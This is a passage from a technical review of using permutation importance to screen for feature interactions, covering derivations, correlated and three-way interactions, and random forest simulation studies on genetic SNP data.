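The first argument is correct but is little use for screening. In the decomposition used here, a main effect depends on how common each value is, not on the zero point. If x₂ is +1 in 60% of rows instead of half, x₁ gains a main effect of 0.2x₁, which accounts for 4% of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the rest. Exact purity is rare because even a small imbalance creates a main effect, but one this weak is easy to miss among hundreds of features. Permutation importance barely changes, staying at 2 for x₁ and falling to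 1.92 for x₂.

Cox's argument is about what is usual, and genetics may be an exception. Lu and Yu (2024), in *Reluctant Interaction Modeling in Generalized Linear Models*, cite research on genes that influence a trait jointly rather than individually. Liu and Ruan (2020), in *A Self-Penalizing Objective Function for Scalable Interaction Detection*, describe estimates for Crohn's disease in which the main effects of known variants explain 21.5% of heritability and interactions might explain up to 80% of the rest. These estimates suggest that interactions could be large in total, but they don't show that the interacting genes lack main effects, which is what would make a search based on heredity fail.

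Lu and Yu's method avoids both heredity and importance ranking. It fits a model of the main effects and then tests every product x_jx_k by adding it alone, so it estimates only one number per pair. With about two million candidate products, the whole procedure took under 30 seconds on an Apple M1 processor. Such a scan removes much of the reason to screen when the goal is to find simple products in the data. However, it does not show which interactions a given neural network or forest has learned, and it can miss interactions that no product approximates.

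### Interactions that a model has learned from noise

If the model is not exactly right, permutation importance depends on how well each learned term matches the true one. Let g be the true conditional mean, with terms g_S, and f the fitted model, with terms f_S. With independent features and held-out rows,

PI_j = 2 Σ Cov(g_S, f_S), summing over the sets S that contain j.

When f equals g, each covariance is a variance and the sum is T_j. A term the model has learned with the wrong sign contributes a negative amount, and a term absent from the data contributes nothing.

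Suppose that x₁ and x₂, which are each +1 or −1 as before, are unrelated to the outcome, but the model has learned a term c·x₁x₂ by fitting noise. Let r be the model's error without this term. The squared error is (r − c)² in about half the rows and (r + c)² in the others, so it averages r² + c². Shuffling x₁ changes the sign of the term in about half the rows, which raises the error in some of them and lowers it in others, but the average remains r² + c². The importance of x₁ is therefore zero in expectation, whatever the size of c.

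That suits an analyst who wants to find real patterns in the data, but it is a serious failure for anyone who wants to know how the model behaves. A lender's model might treat one combination of age and postcode very differently from all others because of a few odd training cases, and a permutation ranking on held-out rows could give both features a score near zero.

Ranking features by the average squared change in the prediction, instead of the rise in error, fixes this. It requires the same shuffles and model runs but no outcomes. The average squared change equals twice the feature's total effect in the fitted model, whether or not the model is accurate, as follows from the second and third steps of the derivation. For the spurious term it is 2c², because half the predictions move by 2c. The threshold guarantee then applies to every interaction in the model. However, features with only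 spurious effects also pass, which increases the number of pairs to test.

The joint permutation contrast in the second stage needs the same change. If the analyst ranks by changes in prediction but then computes the contrast from errors, x₁ and x₂ will pass the ranking but get a contrast of zero. Replacing each rise in error with the corresponding squared change in prediction gives 2c² + 2c² − 2c² = 2c². The H² statistic does not need this change.

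### Interactions that matter in very few rows

Permutation importance is an average over rows, so an interaction with a large effect in only a few rows can get a very low score. Suppose two independent binary flags are each on in 1% of rows, so both are on in one row in 10,000, and the output is 10 higher when both are on. The flags could mark two rarely prescribed drugs that are dangerous only together.

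Shuffling the first flag changes its value in about 2% of rows. The prediction changes only in the 1% of those rows where the second flag is on, so about 0.02% of all predictions move by 10. The first flag's importance is therefore 0.0002 × 10², or about 0.02. A feature that is +1 or −1 with a coefficient of 1 has an importance of 2, a hundred times as much, although changing it never moves a prediction by more than 2.

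This is consistent with the guarantee, because the interaction's variance is only about 0.01. But variance is the wrong measure of size for an analyst who cares about rare, severe cases. The estimate is also poor. In a table of 1,000 rows, the estimated importance is exactly zero about 82% of the time, because the flags never coincide before or after a single shuffle.

Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* for the choices analysts make when processing data. For each combination of the other choices, they measure how much the result varies when one choice changes. Averaging the variance gives the usual indices, but they can also take the largest range. In a synthetic example, the largest range flagged choices that were harmless on average but caused severe problems in rare combinations.

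The same idea works for features. An analyst can set a flag to 0 and then to 1 in every row and record the largest change in any prediction. Each of the two flags scores 10 and the ordinary feature scores 2. The flags don't have to be on together in any row of the table, because the second flag is on in about ten of 1,000 rows, and switching on the first in any of those rows reveals the effect. However, a ranking by maximum is more sensitive to a single erratic prediction. The model must also have learned the effect, and 10,000 training rows would contain only about one example of it.

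### Correlated features

When features are correlated, the second step of the derivation fails because the shuffled value no longer comes from the distribution that x_j has when the others are fixed. Bénard and colleagues show that scikit-learn's version of permutation importance then approaches a sum of three parts. The first is the variance that the other features could not explain if x_j were removed. The second is the variance that x_j would contribute if it varied independently of the others. The third measures how far shuffling shifts the average prediction, and is zero for independent features. They find no clear interpretation for the third part. They also give an example in which permutation importance misses relevant features because the data contain both dependence and interactions.

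A feature can score low because near-copies share its importance. Suppose that the outcome is 2ab, where a and b are independent and each is +1 or −1, and that the table also contains a′, a copy of a. The data don't determine how a model should divide the weight between the copies. If it learns ab + a′b, shuffling a changes the prediction from ±2 to 0 in half the rows, so the importance of a is ½ × 4 = 2. Without the copy it would be 8. With m copies weighted equally, each scores 8/m², so five copies score 0.32 each. Feature b still scores 8, but a threshold of 8 discards every copy of a, so the screen never tests the pair.

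Shuffling the copies together, so that each row receives both values from the same other row, restores the full importance of 8. Grouping strongly correlated features before the ranking is therefore an easy precaution, but the analyst has to decide how strong a correlation justifies it.

Correlation can also raise importance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, simulated an outcome from ten features in a linear formula. Five had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were correlated at 0.9. With 2,000 rows, random forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the other three with the same coefficient, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear models ranked all ten correctly.

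Hooker and Mentch explain the difference by extrapolation. Shuffling one of two correlated features produces rows that rarely occur in the data, with a high value of one feature and a low value of the other. If the features include sex and pregnancy, for example, some rows describe pregnant men. A linear model extends the same line to these rows, but the data barely constrain a flexible model's predictions there. Forests predicted averages of distant data, and neural networks' predictions varied widely between training runs. Both effects can increase the error and therefore the measured importance. *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) concludes in its subtitle that variable importance "requires at least one more model".

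Inflated scores can also cause masking in an interaction screen with a top-k cutoff. In Hooker and Mentch's example using hourly bike rental data, the standard ranking from a random forest put temperature high, but temperature mattered little when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. They point out that a screen based on the standard ranking might have kept temperature and discarded the year.

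The usual fix is to shuffle conditionally. Each row receives a new value of x_j that is plausible given its other features, so the model never has to predict for pregnant men. The two predictions in the second step are then draws from the same distribution again, and importance is twice the variance that remains when the other features are fixed. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) proves that this approach correctly identifies irrelevant features if either the predictive model or the procedure for drawing new values is valid.

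One drawback of conditional shuffling is the computation needed to learn how each feature depends on all the others, which can mean training a thousand extra models for a thousand features. Removing or shuffling each feature and retraining also avoids extrapolation, but takes as many training runs. For forests, Bénard and colleagues offer a method that needs less computation. It ignores every split on the feature and recomputes the predictions from the training data, without growing new trees.

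The second drawback, which matters more for finding interactions, is that all these methods give correlated features lower scores, because each feature adds little once the others are known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of one feature's variance remains once the other is fixed, so in a linear model its conditional importance is 19% of its ordinary importance. Exact copies score zero, so in the example with a, a′ and b, conditional shuffling would give both copies no importance, and any threshold above zero would drop the interaction.

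Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Bénard and colleagues distinguish between finding a small set of features that predicts well, which requires only one of two copies, and finding every influential feature, which requires keeping both. An interaction screen has the second purpose, so it makes sense to group near-copies first and to use conditional shuffling, if at all, on whole groups.

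### Three-way interactions

A permutation ranking can keep the features of a pure three-way interaction, but the pair test can still miss the interaction. One example is the output x₁x₂x₃, where the features are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Its decomposition has a single term, which contains all three features and has variance 1. Each feature has a total effect of 1 and an importance of 2, so it ranks as high as the features of the pure pair x₁x₂.

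For any fixed values of x₁ and x₂, the output is +1 in half the rows and −1 in the other half, so it averages zero. The partial-dependence surface is therefore flat for all three pairs, and an analyst who relied on it would conclude that nothing interacts. With independent features, H² equals V_jk/(V_j + V_k + V_jk). All three variances are zero here, so H² is undefined (0/0).

The joint permutation contrast does respond: each single importance is 2 and so is the joint one, which gives 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. In general, PI_jk is twice the variance of all the terms that contain either feature. It follows that

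PI_j + PI_k − PI_jk = 2 Σ V_S, summing over the sets S that contain both j and k.

This matches the definition in *SAILS* (2026), where two features interact if any term containing both is non-zero. For an exact model with independent features, the contrast is positive for every pair that interacts in this sense and zero for all others.

The contrast does not show how many features an interaction involves. The product x₁x₂x₃ and the sum x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ give the same contrast for every pair:

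| | x₁x₂x₃ | x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of each feature | 2 | 4 |
| Importance of each pair, shuffled jointly | 2 | 6 |
| Contrast for each pair | 2 | 2 |
| Partial dependence on each pair | flat | not flat |
| H² for each pair | undefined | 1 |
| Importance of all three, shuffled jointly | 2 | 6 |

One further run, with all three features shuffled, separates the two models. Adding the three single importances, subtracting the three joint ones and adding the importance of the triple gives twice the variance of the three-way term. The result is 6 − 6 + 2 = 2 for the product and 12 − 18 + 6 = 0 for the sum. A clear contrast and a flat partial-dependence surface for the same pair are therefore a reason to look for a third feature.

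### How much data a model needs to learn a pure interaction

A permutation ranking does not assume heredity, but it can find a pure interaction only if the model has learned it. Computer scientists study how models learn such interactions using parities, which are products of features that are +1 or −1. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), the data look like random noise until the learner has identified the right set of features.

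A small sample can contain enough information to identify an interacting pair. Suppose that one of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand features determines the outcome exactly, as x_jx_k. A wrong pair matches the outcome in any given row with a chance of one half, and in all thirty rows of a sample with a chance of about one in a billion. If we tried every pair on those thirty rows, the chance that any wrong pair would match as well as the right one is less than 1 in 2,000. Finding the pair without trying them all takes more data.

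Liu and Ruan prove how many rows are sufficient for a method of this kind, which gradually adjusts a weight for each feature and takes computing time proportional to p. For main effects, and for interactions that the method can build up one feature at a time from a main effect, the number of rows needs to grow only as log p. For a pure interaction among s features, the guarantee requires rows proportional to p^(2(s−1))·log p, which is p²·log p for a pair. Going from 100 to 1,000 features therefore multiplies the requirement by 1.5 for main effects and by 150 for a pure pair. If computing time may grow as p², as it does when testing every pair, log p growth is enough for pure pairs too. These sizes are sufficient for one method, not minimums for all methods, but they illustrate how a search that avoids listing the pairs may need more rows.

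Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, relate training time to a function's "leap", the largest number of new features the network has to discover at once if it learns the terms in the best order. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one feature to those already found, while the product x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. They conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors, a function with a leap of k takes about p^(k−1) training steps, or p steps if k is 1, with a fresh row at each step.

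On this account, the number of rows needed grows in proportion to p for a pure pair, much as it does for a main effect, to p² for a pure triple and to p³ for a pure four-way product. With 100 features, that is on the order of 100, 10,000 and a million rows. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks with normally distributed features and a particular training procedure, and support the general claim with experiments. Their results assume that the network sees each row only once. They conjecture that reusing rows lowers the requirement to about p^(k/2), or p if k is 1.

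Other algorithms can need fewer rows. *The Generative Leap* (2025) gives an efficient algorithm that learns a parity-like function of r normally distributed inputs from about p^(r/2) rows, the best possible within a broad class of algorithms. For r = 3 and 100 features, that is about 1,000 rows. A permutation screen can benefit only if the model under examination was trained with such an algorithm, and most are not. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), standard training fails to learn the product of all the features even when there are only moderately many.

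Abbe and colleagues also find that networks learn in stages. The error plateaus until the network finds the next set of features, then drops quickly. If training stops on a plateau, the features of the next term will have almost no importance, although longer training would have raised it. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can prolong the plateau. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) finds that dropout slows the learning of an interaction by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of features involved.

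Main effects help a model learn interactions during training, even though the permutation ranking does not require them. *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (Ruan, Liu and Jordan, 2025) analyses a model that learns a weight for each feature. If a feature has no main effect and its partners all have zero weight, increasing its weight may not improve the training objective. Once the partners' weights are well above zero, increasing it does improve the objective. The model can therefore learn a pair in sequence if one of the features has a main effect. If neither does, it has to find both together. Greedy trees struggle with pure interactions for the same reason.

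## Simulations with random forests on genetic data

Geneticists were among the first to test importance screens, because a genome study has far too many pairs of features to test one by one. The features are single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places in the genome where the DNA letter varies between people. For each SNP, the dataset records whether a person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer letter. A study of 500,000 SNPs has about 125 billion pairs.

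In theory, a threshold on permutation importance keeps every large interaction the model has learned. Simulations can show how often random forests learn large interactions, because the researchers choose which SNPs cause the disease and so know what a screen should find.

### Early tests against one-at-a-time screening

Lunetta, Hayward and colleagues (2004), in *Screening large-scale association study data*, compared two ways of shortening a list of SNPs. One ranked them by permutation importance in a random forest, divided by its standard error across trees. The other used Fisher's exact test, which checks each SNP separately for an association with the disease. For each setting they simulated 100 datasets of 500 people with the disease and 500 without it. The risk SNPs acted in groups of two or four, with the SNPs in each group multiplying one another's effects, and any of several groups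 could cause the disease. Each dataset contained only four of the risk SNPs and 96 or 996 SNPs that had no effect.

The forest usually gave a shorter list than Fisher's test. When 16 pairs of SNPs could cause the disease, an analyst had to keep the top 15 of 100 SNPs from the forest to have an 80% chance of retaining all four risk SNPs, compared with 44 from Fisher's test. A two-stage screen would then test 105 pairs with the forest's list and 946 with the list from Fisher's test. The advantage was smaller when eight groups of four SNPs could cause the disease (37 SNPs against 43). In that setting with 1,000 SNPs, the forest did worse than Fisher's test if the analyst kept a long list.

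A second experiment shows that interactions caused the improvement. Lunetta and colleagues again put four risk SNPs among 96 others, but varied how many of the four belonged to the same interacting group. Each risk SNP had the same average effect on the disease in every version, so Fisher's test performed about equally well in all of them. The forest performed better when more of the risk SNPs shared a group. To have an 80% chance of retaining all four, an analyst using the forest had to keep 50 SNPs when each came from a different group, 34 when they formed two pairs, 22 when three shared a group, and 5 when all four did.

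These results made forests look like a good first stage. *Two-stage approach for identifying single-nucleotide polymorphisms associated with rheumatoid arthritis* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2007) used a forest to screen 9,187 simulated SNPs, then analysed the SNPs that passed with Bayesian networks, which model how variables depend on one another. But every risk SNP in the published results of Lunetta and colleagues also had a main effect for the forest to start from, because multiplying risks raises the average risk of everyone who carries the SNP. In the setting with 16 pairs, one copy of the rarer letter raised the risk by 46% on average.

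### What happens as the number of SNPs grows

In *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data* (2012), Winham, Colby and colleagues varied the number of SNPs from 10 to 1,000. They too simulated 500 cases and 500 controls, with 100 replicates per setting, and grew 5,000 trees per forest. In their first simulation, up to four SNPs affected the disease, two with only main effects and two that interacted. They counted a SNP as detected if it ranked among the top k, where k was the number of SNPs with an effect.

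As the number of irrelevant SNPs grew, the forest detected fewer SNPs of every kind, but detection fell faster for the interacting ones. A SNP's chance of being detected depended mostly on its main effect. In one setting, the two interacting SNPs explained more of the disease than the two main-effect SNPs did, yet the forest detected them less often because their main effects were weaker.

In simulations with 1,000 independent SNPs, only two of which had an effect, the forest detected those two in 67% and 68% of replicates when they had main effects alone, but in 28% and 29% when they interacted. The formulas imply that the two SNPs contributed almost the same variance in both versions to the underlying trait that determines who gets the disease. Each interacting SNP had a total effect about 1.5 times that of a main-effect SNP, so a model that had learned both formulas exactly would give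 the interacting SNPs higher importance. The forests gave them lower importance because only about 28% of their total effect was a main effect, and the forests had learned little of the rest.

Pure interactions, in which neither SNP has a main effect, were even harder to detect. In a second simulation, two interacting SNPs explained about 1% of the variation in the disease. When both had main effects, the detection rate started high and fell steadily as the number of SNPs grew. When only one did, the forest usually detected that SNP but was much less likely to detect its partner. When neither did, the detection rate was near zero in every table with more than 10 SNPs. The forest's error rate was then close to 50%, no better than guessing, so ranking the SNPs could not reveal the interacting pair. Increasing the sample to 10,000 people helped with 10 or 100 SNPs, but the detection rate remained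 extremely low with 1,000.

Winham and colleagues explain this by how rarely two interacting SNPs appear in the same tree. Their forests had 5,000 trees and considered a random tenth of the SNPs at each split. If no SNP has a main effect, each is about equally likely to provide a tree's first split, so with 1,000 SNPs about 10 trees start with one member of the pair. The partner is a candidate for at least one of the next two splits in only about two of those trees. With 10 SNPs, about 1,000 trees start with a member of the pair, and the partner is a candidate in about 190 of them. Later splits give the pair more chances to appear together, but with fewer people left in each branch.

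This definition of detection is stricter than a screen requires. A SNP that ranks 20th out of 1,000 counts as a failure here but would pass a screen that keeps the top 50. Winham and colleagues report that the results did not change dramatically when they counted a fixed percentage of the SNPs as detected, so the strict definition probably isn't the main reason for the decline. They also found that forests rarely beat logistic regression on one SNP at a time in tables with more than 10 SNPs. They attribute the better results of Lunetta and colleagues to the strong main effects in those simulations and to the choice of Fisher's test, which is not the most powerful test of a single SNP.

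Correlation made some SNPs harder to detect and others easier. People tend to inherit neighbouring SNPs together, so a SNP may have several near-copies in the data. When only one of two interacting SNPs had near-copies, the forest detected that SNP in 6% of replicates and its partner in 51%. With independent SNPs, both figures were below 30%. Splits are shared among near-copies, which lowers the importance of each, but a tree is also more likely to contain at least one of them and can then make use of the partner. Removing near-copies before training could therefore make some interactions harder to find. Grouping them when computing importance avoids that problem because the forest still trains on all of them.

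### Capturing an interaction and detecting one

Wright and colleagues distinguish between capturing an interaction and detecting it. In their example, a variant in the MDR1 gene has very little effect on the risk of Parkinson's disease by itself but interacts with exposure to pesticides. A forest captures the interaction if it ranks the variant high, but the rank doesn't show that the variant interacts with anything. Detecting the interaction requires a measure that also identifies the variant and pesticides as a pair. A screen only needs to capture interactions in its first stage but has to detect them in its second.

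Wright and colleagues simulated both tasks with 1,000 people and 100 SNPs. Two SNPs could interact, five had only main effects and 93 were noise. They varied the strength of the effects, how common the rarer letters were, the form of the interaction, the forest's settings and the importance measure. They ran 100 replicates of each of the 800 resulting scenarios.

To study how well importance measures capture interactions, Wright and colleagues compared permutation importance with Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on a feature separate cases from controls during training. With moderate effects and equally common letters, Gini importance ranked both interacting SNPs in the top seven in almost every replicate. Permutation importance generally captured few interactions, except when the interacting SNPs also had main effects in the same direction. Wright and colleagues measured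 permutation importance by the loss of classification accuracy, which changes only when a tree's vote switches class. The theoretical link between permutation importance and total effects holds for squared error, so it does not cover this accuracy-based version.

Masking appeared when the five main-effect SNPs had stronger effects. Gini importance then nearly always ranked the two interacting SNPs below those five but above the noise SNPs, so keeping the top seven SNPs would usually have retained the pair, but keeping the top five would have lost it. Permutation importance captured very few of the interactions in these scenarios, again except when the pair had main effects in the same direction. With 2,500 SNPs, both measures captured few interactions.

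Even the scenarios labelled "interaction only" had main effects. In one, the risk of disease was 35% for anyone who lacked the rarer letter at one or both SNPs, and rose to 72% for people with two copies at both. Averaged over the second SNP, the risk was 35%, 42% and 50% for people with zero, one and two copies at the first. Main effects therefore accounted for about 73% of the variance due to the pair. The forests had trouble with interactions that were easier to find than interactions without main effects.

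Wright and colleagues compared three pair measures for detecting interactions. They ranked only the 21 pairs among the seven SNPs that could have an effect, as if a perfect first stage had already removed all the noise. The measures still rarely ranked the interacting pair near the top. With moderate effects, all three ranked the same two SNPs higher when they had only main effects, where a high rank is a false positive, than when they had only an interaction.

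There are several reasons for this odd result:

- One measure is the raw joint importance, the loss of accuracy when both SNPs are shuffled. It includes main effects, so two SNPs with strong main effects score highly whether or not they interact.
- Another is based on how close to the top of the trees the two SNPs split the data. Main effects also bring SNPs closer to the top.
- The third subtracts the joint importance from the sum of the single ones, like the joint permutation contrast, but it does not shuffle. Once a person reaches a split on the chosen SNP, the method sends them left or right at random for the rest of the tree. This also destroys the effects of any SNPs lower down. If SNP A sits above SNP B, randomising A removes the effects of both, so the subtraction counts B's effect twice and leaves a positive score even if the two do not interact.
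- The interaction also affected fewer people. When the rarer letters had a frequency of 20%, about 36% of people carried at least one copy at a given SNP, but only 13% carried copies at both.

The third measure did improve when the interaction was stronger or the letters were more common. Wright and colleagues considered it the best of the three because, in most scenarios, it ranked the pair with only an interaction highest and the pair with none lowest. This supports subtracting the single importances, but the subtraction works only if randomising a feature leaves the others unchanged, as shuffling does.

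Wright and colleagues warned that main effects might also mask interactions in the two-stage approach, where a forest chooses the features and another method tests them for interactions.

### A small test without strong competitors

In *A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association*, Orlenko and Moore (2021) got much better results from permutation importance, under easier conditions. They used a program that evolves formulas linking genes to disease, and set it to make either two-way or three-way interactions as strong as possible. Each dataset had only five features and either 1,000 or 10,000 people, of whom a quarter or half were cases. They generated 100 datasets for each combination. The forests predicted the disease almost perfectly in most datasets.

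Orlenko and Moore then looked for the strongest interaction in each dataset. In one method, they shuffled each feature separately and took the two with the highest importance. In the other, they shuffled every pair jointly and took the pair with the highest joint importance. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each method found the strongest two-way interaction.

| People | Cases | Top two by single importance | Top pair by joint importance |
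|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25% | 92% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 25% | 100% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 100% | 90% |

For three-way interactions, the top three features by single importance were correct in 93–100% of datasets, compared with 48–77% for joint shuffling.

Raw joint importance does not measure interaction, which helps explain why shuffling pairs was worse at finding interacting pairs. Even a very weak main effect can give a pair that does not interact a higher joint importance than one that does. If a model computes 2x₄x₅ + 0.1x₁, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance, the joint importance is 8 for x₄ and x₅ but 8.02 for x₁ and x₄, which do not interact. The joint permutation contrast corrects this. Orlenko and Moore recommended single importance over joint importance, but they did not try the contrast.

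The success rates Orlenko and Moore report don't carry over to a typical screen. Five features form only ten pairs, and the evolved formulas usually gave two of the features no effect. No feature outside the interaction had an effect strong enough to outrank the two that interacted. Orlenko and Moore acknowledge that single importance would be useless if a dataset contained two equally strong interactions, since the top two features might then come from different pairs.

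Orlenko and Moore also compared importance measures on two real datasets, one on Alzheimer's disease with seven SNPs and one on glaucoma with six. Earlier researchers had chosen these SNPs because they showed signs of interacting. Orlenko and Moore measured interactions without a forest by using information gain, which is the information two SNPs together give about the disease minus the sum of what each gives alone. The forests were far less accurate than in the simulations, with balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on cases and on controls) of 62.6% for Alzheimer's disease and 60% for glaucoma.

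In the Alzheimer's data, permutation importance ranked a SNP in the ApoE gene first, which is a well-known risk factor with a large main effect. The second and third SNPs were the pair with the highest information gain. A screen would have needed to keep at least three SNPs to find this interaction, because with two it would have tested only the ApoE SNP with one member of the pair.

The glaucoma data are less encouraging. A SNP with a large main effect again ranked first, but the second and third SNPs came from different pairs, the two strongest in the data. A cutoff of three would have kept only one SNP from each, so neither pair would have been tested. Nobody knows the true interactions in these diseases, so the comparison shows only whether two methods agree on the same small sets of SNPs. Even so, one strong main effect was enough to change which pairs a short list contained.

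### Why greedy trees miss pure interactions

A standard decision tree is greedy. At each step it uses the split that gives the largest immediate reduction in error, regardless of what later splits could achieve. This works badly for an outcome such as x₄x₅, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Splitting on x₄ produces two groups that both average zero, so the error stays the same, even though a further split on x₅ within each group would predict the outcome perfectly. If any other feature has a main effect, the tree will split on that instead.

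Blum, Hiabu and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*, prove that this holds for any pure pair that is independent of the other features: a first split on either member leaves the average outcome in both groups unchanged. They then measured the damage with 500 rows of data from the formula

y = 10(x₁ − 0.5)(x₂ − 0.5) + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + noise,

where each feature is uniform between 0 and 1. The interaction accounts for about two-thirds of the variance apart from noise. In a model that had learned the formula exactly, x₁ and x₂ would each have a permutation importance of 1.39, more than eight times that of any other feature. There would be no masking, and even a cutoff of two would keep the right pair.

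A standard random forest learned some of the interaction, but its predictions were still far from the formula's. Its mean squared error, measured against the formula without noise, was 0.51, compared with 1.03 for always predicting the average outcome and about 0.69 for learning all four main effects but none of the interaction. Two forests with different splitting rules had errors of 0.15 and 0.19. More data helped the standard forest surprisingly little. With a million rows, its error was still larger than that of either alternative with 5,000.

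Irrelevant features made the problem worse. Blum and colleagues increased the total number of features from 4 to 30 for an outcome that consisted almost entirely of pure interactions among three features. The standard random forest's error rose from 0.31 to 1.34, while the error of the better of the two alternatives rose only from 0.17 to 0.33. When the outcome was additive, these two methods performed about equally well at every number of features, so the standard forest's difficulty was specific to the interactions and not a general weakness with many features.

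Changing the forest's settings does not reliably fix the problem. Random forests consider a random subset of the features at each split, and a small subset forces the trees to split on features that don't look useful yet. This helps in some cases, but in the six-feature example the standard forest did best when it considered all the features at every split. Extremely randomised trees, which also choose the split points at random, reduced the error only to 0.42.

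### Splitting rules that find pure interactions

The alternatives that worked evaluate two features together. Random split random forests, one of the two methods that did well in the six-feature example, split the data at random and then make the best available split in each half. They try this several times and keep the attempt that reduces the error most after both steps. If the random split happens to be on x₄, a split on x₅ becomes very useful, and the method can detect this because it evaluates both splits together.

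Interaction forests, the most accurate method in that example, use two features in a single split. In *Interaction Forests*, Hornung and Boulesteix (2021) draw random pairs of features and a random cut point for each. The two cuts divide the data into four corners. The tree can then split along one cut alone, separate any one corner from the other three, or group opposite corners together. The last option can isolate the interaction x₄x₅ in one step, because it separates the rows where x₄ and x₅ have the same sign from those where their signs differ.

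Hornung and Boulesteix tested this on simulated data with 68 features, which form 2,278 pairs. Six features had only main effects, six formed pairs that interacted and also had main effects, six formed pairs with pure interactions, and 50 had no effect. With 500 rows, their measure gave the strong, moderate and weak pure pairs median ranks of 1, 2 and 3. As a baseline, they ranked each pair by the average permutation importance of its two features in an ordinary random forest, which gave the same three pairs median ranks of about 838, 1,023 and 1,256.

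The baseline ranks make the ordinary forest look worse as a first stage than it was, at least for the strong pair. With 1,000 rows, that pair's median rank was 745, and 738 pairs contain at least one of the twelve features with main effects. The strong pure pair therefore usually came soon after all of those pairs, which suggests that its two members ranked close to 13th and 14th individually. A cutoff of ten would have missed them because the main effects masked them, but a cutoff of twenty would probably have kept them and required only 190 tests. The weak pair, with a median rank of about 1,150, was much further down among the features with no effect, where a slightly longer list would not have helped.

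*Unity Forests* (Hornung and Hapfelmeier, 2026) proposed a method that changes only the top of each tree. It grows 500 random versions of the first three levels, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and completes the tree in the usual way. A split that doesn't separate the outcomes by itself can therefore be kept if a later split depends on it. Unlike ordinary permutation importance, the method's importance measure uses only the best 1% of each feature's splits in those top levels and shuffles the feature among the rows that reach them. It does this because a feature with no main effect is useful only after a split on its partner, so averaging over all its splits would hide its effect.

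On data from the same design with 68 features, this measure reliably identified features that had only pure interactions when given enough data, while ordinary importance measures did not. With 100 rows, however, it could hardly distinguish any informative features from noise, and ordinary permutation importance did better on almost all of them. For interacting features that also had main effects, it was no better than ordinary measures and sometimes worse. An analyst who used it alone could therefore miss some interactions that an ordinary ranking finds easily.

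Neither interaction forests nor unity forests remove the need for a screen in a genome study. When a table has more than 100 features, interaction forests first select 5,000 promising pairs and ignore the rest, and Hornung and Boulesteix acknowledge that this may lose some relevant interactions. Across 168 real datasets, Hornung and Hapfelmeier found that unity forests ranked cases above controls more accurately than random forests in 114 and less accurately in 45, but most differences were small. Strong pure interactions may be uncommon in such data, in which case an ordinary forest misses little.

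### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested the screen under very different conditions.

| Study | Features | Features outside the interaction | Had the forest learned the interaction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunetta and colleagues | 100 or 1,000 | Other risk SNPs with equal main effects, and noise | Yes, helped by main effects | Usually a shorter list than Fisher's test |
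| Winham and colleagues | 10 to 1,000 | Up to two main-effect SNPs, and noise | Hardly, for pure pairs in tables of 100 or more | Pure pairs almost never detected |
| Wright and colleagues | 100 or 2,500 | Two or five main-effect SNPs, and noise | In part | Interacting SNPs often below main-effect SNPs |
| Orlenko and Moore | 5 | Little or no effect | Yes, almost perfectly | Correct pair in 92–100% of datasets |
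| Hornung and Boulesteix | 68 | Up to twelve features with main effects, and noise | In part, for the strong pure pair | Strong pure pair just below main-effect features |

The number of features matters mainly because it affects whether the forest learns the interaction. Blum and colleagues' forests had trouble even with only six features, because four main effects drew splits away from the interacting pair. Lunetta and colleagues' forests did well with 100 features because the interacting SNPs had main effects of their own. Competing main effects therefore make a greedy tree less likely to learn the interaction, and they push the interacting features down the ranking even if the tree does learn it.

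An analyst can deal with the second problem by keeping more features, but not the first, so it is worth checking what the forest has learned before relying on its ranking. Winham and colleagues advise against screening with a forest whose prediction error is high, because its ranking will not reveal the true causes even if they exist. A low error does not guarantee that the forest has learned the important effects. In the six-feature example, the random forest's error was half that of always predicting the average, yet it missed much of the largest effect in the data. A better check is to train an interaction forest or a neural network on the same data. If that model predicts new cases clearly better, the random forest has probably missed something, and the analyst should compute the importances from the better model.

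Recent work in genetics often avoids ranking individual SNPs by importance. *Evaluation of epistasis detection methods for quantitative phenotypes* (2026) compares eight methods that scan SNP pairs directly, none of which uses a random forest as a first stage. Scanning every pair avoids first-stage masking but can still miss interactions. In simulations in *Turning heterogeneity of statistical epistasis networks to an advantage* (2026), four of the six tools tested ranked only two of the four true pairs in their top 15. *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* (2025) notes that exhaustive scans are also hard to compute and require very strict significance thresholds. It describes a test for the combined effect of many interactions at once. This test can find evidence of interactions too weak to detect separately, but a positive result does not by itself identify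 the pairs.

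## Simulations that screen neural networks and boosted trees

A random forest can rank interacting features highly only if it has learned the interaction, and other models often learn interactions better. Boosted trees are small trees added one at a time, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports an experiment in which a neural network and boosted trees from the XGBoost library gave extra weight to the two leading interacting features. A random forest trained on the same kind of data spread importance evenly over the top five features, so a short list from the forest would be more likely to omit one of the pair.

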